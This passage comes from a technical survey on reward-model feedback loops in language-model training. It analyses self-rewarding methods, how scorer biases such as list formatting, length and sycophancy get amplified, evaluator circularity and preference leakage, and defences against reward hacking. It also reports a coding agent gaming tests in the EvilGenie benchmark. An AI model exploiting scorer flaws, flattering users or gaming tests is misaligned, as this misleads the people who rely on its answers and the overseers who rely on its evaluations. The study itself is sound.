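The loop gets tighter still when there is no separate scorer. A policy trained with DPO can rank its own new answers by implied reward, build pairs from the ranking, and run DPO on them. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, analyse this as two alternating steps:

1. Hold the policy fixed and choose the labels that minimise its DPO loss. These are the labels the policy already agrees with.
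2. Hold the labels fixed and train the policy to reduce the loss further.

The paper proves that the procedure converges, since each step lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and the loss can't fall below zero. But the proof doesn't involve human preferences, and the policy converges towards agreement with itself.

When a scorer is trained on its own labels, a slight preference between two equally good answers can grow stronger with every round. Wang and colleagues suspect that such accumulated bias explains why self-rewarding models of around 7 billion parameters can stop improving after a few rounds.

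CREAM, a method from Wang and colleagues, has the previous round's model rank the same answers as the current model. The less the two rankings agree, the more CREAM softens the training labels, using the same kind of soft-label loss that other methods apply to doubtful human labels. This keeps the policy from becoming ever more certain because of an unreliable label. Wang and colleagues report that CREAM made the rewards more consistent and improved the policy.

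### Voting across runs and rounds

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, apply a similar idea to reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. The model judges each pair eight times. Each verdict counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second, and the pseudo-label is

sign(average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's past pseudo-labels).

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, giving an average of −0.25, while past labels average +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the pseudo-label favours the second answer even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. The model then earns a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the pseudo-label and loses 1 for each that doesn't, with a bonus of 0.1 for matching verdicts whose critiques most resemble the others.

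The history makes the labels more stable, but it also makes old mistakes slower to correct. If a pair has had the same label in every earlier round, even eight opposing verdicts only bring the sum to zero, so the pair has no label for that round, and its label can't switch until a later one.

The share of correct labels rose from 80.3% at the start to 91.5% after 320 steps. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on five reward model benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for reinforcement learning on human labels and 71.7 for simple majority voting. Without the history, the score was 70.4, slightly worse than with no training. Removing the remaining wrong labels near the end made almost no difference, so a small share of errors seems to do little harm.

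The paper describes the method as free of human annotation, but Liang and colleagues used human labels to help select the data. They first dropped every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, which left about 12,000 harder pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer couldn't do this with unlabelled answers from a policy, and the effect of this filtering on the results is unknown.

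### What consistency can detect

If a judge prefers one answer, then prefers the other when their order is reversed, at least one verdict must be wrong. Liang and colleagues' training reduced this problem. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on two benchmarks rose from 59.9 to 65.2, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders.

Agreement among a judge's verdicts is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 70% of the time on four-fifths of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the rest because of some bias. A majority vote of nine independent verdicts is right 90% of the time on the first group and 10% of the time on the second. Overall accuracy rises from 62% to 74%, even though accuracy on the biased pairs falls from 30% to 10%. Training the judge on the majority verdicts makes it more consistent on both groups, including in its errors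 on the biased pairs.

This explains how ConsistRM's labels could improve so much even if consistency does not detect errors in general. The model was already right on most of its training pairs, so moving towards its usual verdict mostly meant moving towards the correct one. But its usual verdict is wrong on answers that exploit the scorer.

Comparing successive models has the same limitation. If both models rank flattering responses higher, their rankings agree perfectly and CREAM leaves the labels at full strength. It softens labels that changed in the latest round of training, which will include many close calls, but it does not detect a bias that was present from the beginning.

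The signal also has to be hard to fake. When Liang and colleagues replaced the bonus for similar critiques with one for high token probabilities, a measure of the model's confidence, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 68.2 to about 65.4. They attribute the drop to the model becoming confident whether or not it was right.

### How much retained data helps

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, by Ferbach and colleagues, gives a theory of the policy's side of the loop. In their model, each round repeatedly draws K outputs and selects one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, then retrains on the selections. No output can become more than K times as likely in one round, so a small K slows the process. When K is very large, the rounds have the same effect as the previous section's repeated resets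 with β = 1.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* also proves that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Progress therefore slows as the outputs' rewards become more similar.

Keeping some original data in every round changes the outcome. If s is the share of original data, the next model is

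p_{t+1} = s · p₀ + (1 − s) · (distribution of selected outputs),

where p₀ is the original distribution. Every output keeps at least a fraction s of its original probability, so nothing disappears. With half original data, for instance, an output that began at 10% can't fall below 5%.

In the earlier example with answers A and B, A starts at 20% and scores one point higher than B. When K is very large, A's share approaches 100% with no original data, settles at about 88% with 10% original data, and settles at about 44% with 50%. If A's higher score is a mistake, the original data reduce its effect, but A still ends up more than twice as common as it was at the start.

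*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, that support the same conclusion. An attacker corrupted the selection of images used to retrain the model. Adding real images moved the model's output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount of them wasn't enough to defend against the attack.

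These results concern models that generate outputs. For the scorer, the equivalent of the original data is the human labels, which both West-of-N and semi-supervised reward modelling keep in every round. Those labels keep the scorer's scores for the old answers in line with people's judgements. They can correct its scores for new answers only where the same standards clearly apply.

### Loops with an outside verifier

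A scorer can also be trained on labels from another source. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) retrained a reward model in every round on the policy's latest solutions to mathematics problems. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the steps of each solution, which took about 7,500 queries per round. The policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B, was then trained with DPO on pairs chosen by the updated reward model.

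The policy's average score on mathematics tests rose from 62.7 in the first round to 65.8 in the third, and the reward model also became better at finding incorrect steps. DeepSeek-V3 makes mistakes too, but its labels don't change to match the reward model's. If the policy produces a bad argument that the reward model scores highly, DeepSeek-V3 may label it as wrong in the next round.

Known final answers allow a more direct correction. In a separate experiment with one round of DPO, Tu and colleagues used high-scoring solutions with wrong answers as the rejected half of training pairs. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 62.8 to 64.0. Confidence filtering would tend to keep such solutions as the preferred half, because the reward model rates them highly.

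The study has no control in which the reward model retrained on its own labels, so it can't show how much of the three-round gain came from outside labelling. The benefit also depended on the starting model. The best single-round version raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 25.4 to 26.5. Checking final answers also requires problems with known solutions, so for a summary or a piece of advice, the outside labels would have to come from people or from another model with its own biases.

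## How the scorer's biases are reinforced

A shared reward model inherits a bias when it favours a trait because the annotators did, and adds a bias when it favours the trait more than they did. Keeping the original human labels in the training data can weaken an added bias, because the labels conflict with it, but they reflect any inherited bias. Overwriting them with the scorer's labels removes this correction.

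### Where the biases come from

Some added bias comes from the language model that the reward model is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. They then used the reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about freedom and achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and friendship higher. The difference can't come from the annotators, because both kinds of model learned from the same labels.

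More preference data narrowed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. The bias is easy to measure with one-word answers, but those measurements don't show how much it affects the scores of ordinary answers.

Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more likely an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. Such a bias could skew comparisons between the policy's answers and offline answers from other models.

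A reward model can also turn a weak pattern in the labels into a strong preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one trait: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. On average, the traits correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

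The training data may explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Those answers may also have been better in other ways, but the reward model may have learned to reward the list itself.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a policy inherit bias from its reward model. The policy's task was to recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers flipped a growing share of the preference labels to match gender stereotypes, trained standard reward models on those labels, and used the models to select answers for training the policy. The more labels they flipped, the more often the policy's recommendations followed the stereotype. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the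 training.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, so hiring more annotators and averaging their choices wouldn't remove the error. They propose ways to test this but have not yet measured an effect.

### What the human labels can correct

Suppose that people choose a list over equally good prose 65.5% of the time, and that the scorer chooses it 89.5% of the time, which is how often the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the list version. If a policy learns only whether an answer is a list, its best response to the labels is:

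| Source of labels | How often the list wins | Policy's best gap | Increase in the odds of a list at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 65.5% | 0.64 | 1.9 times |
| Half people, half scorer | 77.5% | 1.24 | 3.4 times |
| Scorer only | 89.5% | 2.14 | 8.5 times |

Keeping human labels on half of the pairs removes much of the added bias. But even with human labels on every pair, the odds rise by a factor of 1.9, because that part of the preference came from the annotators. A developer who thinks formatting shouldn't matter would need a different source of judgement.

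The calculation also assumes that the human-labelled pairs include lists. The equivalent assumption may not hold for a trait that appears only in the policy's new answers.

### How quickly a favoured trait spreads

Over repeated rounds, a small bonus for a trait can make that trait dominant. Suppose the trait appears in a share p of the policy's answers, the scorer adds a bonus b to every answer that has it, and the rest of the score has the same distribution with and without the trait.

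In an ideal round of training, the rest of the score affects both groups equally and cancels, leaving

new odds of the trait = old odds × exp(b/β).

If the scorer's bonus b for a trait equals β, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the trait by e, about 2.72. This happens again every round when the latest policy becomes the reference for the next. A trait that starts in 10% of answers has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. After three rounds, the odds are 0.11 × e³, or 2.23, so the trait appears in 69% of answers.

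The last column below drops the assumption of equal quality and makes answers with the trait worse by half a unit of r/β:

| Rounds | Equal quality, moving reference | Equal quality, fixed reference | Trait lowers quality, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% | 33% |

A trait can spread even while it makes answers worse, if the scorer's bonus for it is larger than the loss of quality the scorer detects. A rare trait is also easy to miss at first. With a moving reference, and when answers with and without the trait are equally good, a trait that starts in 1% of answers is still below 7% after two rounds but reaches 60% after five.

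### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a trait that annotators may reward without meaning to. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training increases it. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. After ideal training, the share of agreeing answers changes by

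Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than corrections do. The change is small if the starting policy almost always corrects the user, because there is little agreement to amplify.

When β is large, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers score higher on average, but when β is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. If the starting policy agrees half the time and β = 2, one round lowers agreement to 45%. But if each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, agreement rises to 52% after the second round and 69% after the third. A developer who checked only the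 first round would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues trace the average score gap to the annotators. For each possible pairing of an agreeing answer with a correction, they take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average these log-odds. If Bradley–Terry describes people's choices correctly and data is unlimited, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when this average is positive.

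Strong preferences count for more than weak ones. If people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten but only 1% on the tenth, the average log-odds are negative (−0.09), so counting which answer usually wins would give the wrong prediction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake higher, on average, than answers that correct it. They added mistaken user suggestions to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

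The best-of-N result follows partly from the method, since a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to select it. But the researchers had measured the score gap on a different model's answers, so the test shows that the gap carries over between policies. It doesn't show that annotators caused the gap, because the experiment didn't examine the reward models' training labels.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. If m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers and m₀ is the average for corrections, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

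λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀)).

This correction gives the policy closest to the ordinary result of training among all those that agree no more often than the starting policy. In the example above, one round needs no penalty, but preventing an increase in agreement over three rounds takes a penalty of 0.53 in each round. The correction does not reduce any sycophancy the starting policy already has.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty. To use it, a developer would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The policy might also agree with a user because it would have given the same answer anyway. Gaebler and colleagues therefore compare the policy's answer with its answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and count only the difference as sycophancy. When they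 penalised that difference, the trained models' ratings of poems and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether users said they liked the work.

Sycophancy may be hard to remove from the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from a model's internal representation reduced several simpler biases, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

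### From slightly longer answers to much longer ones

A trained policy can greatly exaggerate a small skew in its data, such as a preference for longer answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in two human-labelled datasets. Preferred answers were on average 5% longer in Anthropic's dialogue data (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries (37.9 against 35.2). DPO policies trained on the data wrote answers about twice as long on average, and the answers grew longer as β fell.

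Pairing a policy's highest-scored and lowest-scored samples can amplify the scorer's biases. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ranked a DPO-trained policy's samples by the policy's own implicit reward and paired the best with the worst. The preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although the UltraFeedback pairs first used to train the policy had almost no length bias. Training on the new pairs makes long answers more common, so the next round has more of them to choose from.

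Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per character from each response's score before choosing the pairs, which changed the average length difference within pairs from 1,031 characters to −21. They also mixed some of the original UltraFeedback pairs into each round. Those labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, but they helped offset the policy's own judgements in the same way human labels would. With both changes, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by more than 8 points for each of two starting models.

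The labels may not cause all of the growth in answer length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's own loss is sensitive to length, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities. DPO tends to make the preferred answer more likely when it is the longer one, but when the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly suppresses it without making the shorter one much more likely. If so, even a scorer with no length bias wouldn't fully prevent answers from getting longer.

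Park and colleagues' remedy is to add a length penalty to DPO's loss. At the same average length, policies trained with the penalty had win rates nearly 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 points higher on summaries than policies trained with ordinary DPO and a large β to keep answers short. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour longer ones, so matching their lengths makes the comparison fairer.

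A scorer may now favour short answers instead of long ones. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones, which were either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. The correction had made these models favour short answers even when they were wrong.

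### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Penalising one trait can also increase the reward for another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

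They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for a stated probability that each trivia answer was right:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean length in tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

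The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at its highest setting, the policy was right less often on trivia and slightly more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence about the same, so the penalty caused the change. A measure of sycophancy showed no clear effect.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit another trait. Reward models already tend to penalise expressions of doubt, which also make answers longer. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. At the highest penalty setting, a ten-token phrase of doubt lowers the score by another 0.8 points.

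The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the penalty did harm. Stated confidence rose only 4 points while trivia accuracy fell 15, and the estimate of that fall is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for the final accuracy. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy by leaving less room to recall or work out a fact. The experiment didn't test whether the policy had come to rely more on sounding confident, and it used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

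The same paper proves more generally that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. The proof uses four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test data. The test results are identical, but the correction succeeds for some policies and fails for others because each produces different answers after training.

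When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to all prompts, a published length correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger for three of the four newer models, with shorter answers now tending to score higher. Training loops choose between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure would have been misleading.

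Correcting one trait doesn't always disturb others. Gaebler and colleagues built a reward from dozens of separately scored behaviours and changed the weights on a few. The targeted behaviours shifted, while the others they measured stayed fairly stable. However, they trained only once, on the best answers from a fixed pool, which gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit a neglected trait than repeated sampling does.

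### When a bias is a fault

A preference for a trait such as length isn't necessarily a mistake, because longer answers can contain more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates some of this benefit from length itself. With the standard reference answers, DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. With reference answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Length therefore accounted for some of the improvement, but not most of it.

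Asking people to judge pairs that differ in only one trait can show whether they share the scorer's preference. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. People mostly shared the preference for lists, while the preferences for jargon and vagueness look like faults. Reward models also chose agreeable answers about as often as people did, but often on different pairs, so similar overall rates can hide disagreement.

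People's preferences don't always determine which answer should score higher. Annotators might sincerely prefer recommendations that follow gender stereotypes, or answers that confirm their own mistakes, but a developer may still have good reason not to reproduce those preferences. Between "Love" and "Freedom", there may be no correct answer, and the concern is that the choice of base model determines which one scores higher without anyone having intended it.

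Even a preference that people hold and a developer accepts can become a fault if training exaggerates it. If people choose lists over equally good prose 65.5% of the time, an accurate scorer gives lists a bonus of 0.64. Starting from a policy that uses lists half the time, one ideal round at β = 1 raises their share to 65.5%. Three such rounds with a moving reference raise it to 87%, and a single round at β = 0.1 raises it to 99.8%. At 99.8%, the policy would almost never offer the prose that people chose in 34.5% of pairs.

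## Checks from outside the loop

A rising score from the shared reward model can't show that training worked. Coste and colleagues note that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score.

Agreement with the scorer's labels is no better as evidence, because a policy that learns to rank every pair as labelled will agree with all of them, even if 30% are wrong.

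### When the evaluator has already shaped the answers

Researchers in machine translation have measured this circularity. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference: using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the top scores of one of three quality metrics. The same metrics then scored its English-to-Chinese translations:

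| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

On each of the three metrics, the model trained on data selected by that metric scored best. Filtering also scored higher than random choice on all three, so it probably helped, but the scores can't show which filter was best.

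The distortion was stronger when a metric chose the final translation from 20 candidates. Choosing with the COMET metric raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. Normally, people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time when the gain is that large. But the score on chrF, which counts matching character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Human ratings of a similar system showed the same kind of distortion. Choosing with BLEURT, a metric that correlates strongly with COMET, also distorted COMET's scores, though less, so evaluating with a related metric doesn't solve the problem.

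### How a second evaluator can share the fault

Two models can share a fault because they learned from the same preference data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the scorers, and again with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more cases where further training made the policy worse.

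A shared base model can have the same effect. When one reward model picked the best of many answers, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its picks higher than those from other runs did, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. Christian and colleagues traced differences in reward models' values to the probabilities their base models gave to words before preference training. An evaluator that starts from the scorer's base model may therefore not be independent, even if it is trained on new preference labels.

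Two unrelated models can also share a bias towards long answers. If the scorer and the judge both have it, the policy can raise both scores by writing more. Comparing answers of similar length would expose this, but only a developer who already suspected that length was affecting the scores would think to do it.

Models share more errors than their variety suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated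 the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't explain why, and some of the disagreement with the human labels may come from disagreement among the labelers.

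### Preference leakage

The same circularity arises when one language model supplies training data and a related one judges the model trained on it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

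Suppose GPT-4o says its own student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time, while Gemini says GPT-4o's student wins only 40% of the time. The average for GPT-4o's student is 50%, and GPT-4o's verdict is 20% above that average. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%. The leakage score is the mean of the two, so it is 20% here. The measured scores, averaged over both benchmarks, were:

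| Pair of models, each supplying data and judging | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If there are no ties, both halves of the score depend on how much more often GPT-4o picks its own student than Gemini picks that student, so the score can't show which judge is biased. Gemini is in every pair with a large score, so it may account for much of the effect. A score near zero could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama share the same bias.

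Further tests used only Mistral-7B models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage was 19–22% when the data came from a model trained on the judge's answers. It was 8.9% when the judge was closely related to the model that generated the data, and 2.8% when the two were more distantly related. Leakage grew with the share of related-model data in the training set, with no clear threshold below which that data was safe.

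A reward model labels answers rather than writing them. In the test closest to this, GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between two answers, and the student learned from those choices through DPO. Leakage was much smaller, with a score of 5.2%. But the test covered one student and one round of training, and a single round gives much less opportunity to exploit the judge than a repeated loop.

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%, so a judge can evidently favour a familiar style without being able to identify whose it is.

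### Four checks, from most to least independent

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels on the policy's answers | Anything the labellers notice, including faults common to all the models | Tastes the new labellers share with the original ones | People's time, whenever the policy changes substantially |
| A checkable answer | Wrong answers that score highly | Poor tone or judgement, and mistakes the test doesn't cover | Writing tests or solutions, which is impossible for many tasks |
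| A scorer trained on separate data | Memorised labels and accidents of one dataset | Biases common to both groups of annotators or both base models | Preference pairs withheld from the main scorer |
| An ensemble trained on the same data | Errors that vary with the random seed | Anything all the members learned | Training and running several scorers |

As a first check, people should compare the policy's new answers with answers from the starting model and the offline dataset. If both answers in a pair came from the policy, they would share its style, so the comparison would not show whether the reward model overrates that style. Estimating a win rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 comparisons, and halving that margin takes four times as many. New human labels used to retrain the reward model in each round can't also be used to check it, so the developer needs a separate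 batch.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) shows how to limit the expense of human evaluation. The researchers reserved one metric for selecting translations, evaluated the results with five others, and used human evaluation for only one language pair. One of the five came from the same family as the selecting metric, so the human evaluation is the most independent check.

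Human labels can also help correct a cheaper judge. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer than wrongly rejected it. Adjusting its verdicts with a held-out set reduced the difference from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it.

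An objective check, such as running code on tests, is as independent of the reward model as a human label, but it covers less of what makes an answer good. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, runs code on tests the model can see and on hidden ones. The hidden tests caught nearly all the cheating on clearly specified problems. In three cases, however, Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both sets of tests, because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

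The third check requires splitting the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset, then optimised a policy against one and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The problem was probably worse than the gap indicated, because both reward models had the same pretraining data. Splitting the data may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Pace and colleagues cite evidence that doubling the preference data raises accuracy by only about one percentage point. Like cross-fitting, though, this check can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

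Benchmarks for reward models test the scorer rather than the trained policy, so they are not on the list. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that focusing on benchmark accuracy can also hide badly calibrated scores.

### What ensembles could and couldn't fix

In 2023, ensembles looked like a promising defence against over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

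mean − λ · variance.

Suppose four members score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it −3. The mean is 1, the lowest score is −3, and the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is −1. If all five wrongly score the answer 2, all three methods return 2.

With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, best-of-N selection did not over-optimise when it used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised score. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, selection by the mean score alone still over-optimised. Under PPO, the lowest and penalised scores also needed a KL penalty, but one-twentieth the size that a single reward model needed. Ensembles of four or five reward models were enough.

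These results came from a gold model with random label noise, which is a favourable case because random mistakes are unlikely to make the members learn the same wrong rule. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

One study pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them.

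Reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N selection with the largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. These figures may be too high because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, but the ensembles also did better when PaLM 2 was the judge. Pretraining several models from scratch takes much more compute than fine-tuning one model several times.

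Even these ensembles didn't stop the policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in the helpfulness data, but in roughly half of the trained policy's answers. On the summarisation task, the average length of the policy's summaries doubled.

The shared training data explains part of this. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, so every member of the ensemble could learn that longer was better. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the original data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensemble members tend to disagree on close calls, but they disagree too little on answers unlike anything in their training data.

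### Pessimistic reward models

A later method trains a single reward model to be cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model, use it to pick the best of 64 sampled answers, and then adjust it to reduce

(average score of its picks − average score of a reference policy's answers) + w · (loss on the human preference pairs).

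The first part lowers the scores of the answers that the reward model currently rates highest. The second part keeps the model consistent with the preference data, and w sets the balance between the two parts. After each adjustment, the model selects the highest-rated answers again.

They then trained policies with PPO to summarise Reddit posts. A language model judged how often the policies' summaries beat human-written ones:

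| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that followed when PPO optimised the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary model with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism mostly served as a substitute for the penalty. It helped more when the task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, where a known classifier defined the true reward. The pessimistic policy scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

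A pessimistic reward model learns from the same preference pairs as before, so it is not an outside check. It can lower the score of an answer for which those pairs provide little evidence. But if the annotators consistently favoured long answers, removing that preference from the model would increase the loss on their labels.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize brings another model's judgement into the loop while the policy is still training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a cycle that repeats every five training steps:

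1. GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 recent answers with their reward model scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above average for their prompt.
2. It writes a penalty for a habit, such as asking several questions at once. The system keeps the penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. Each cycle adds at most one.
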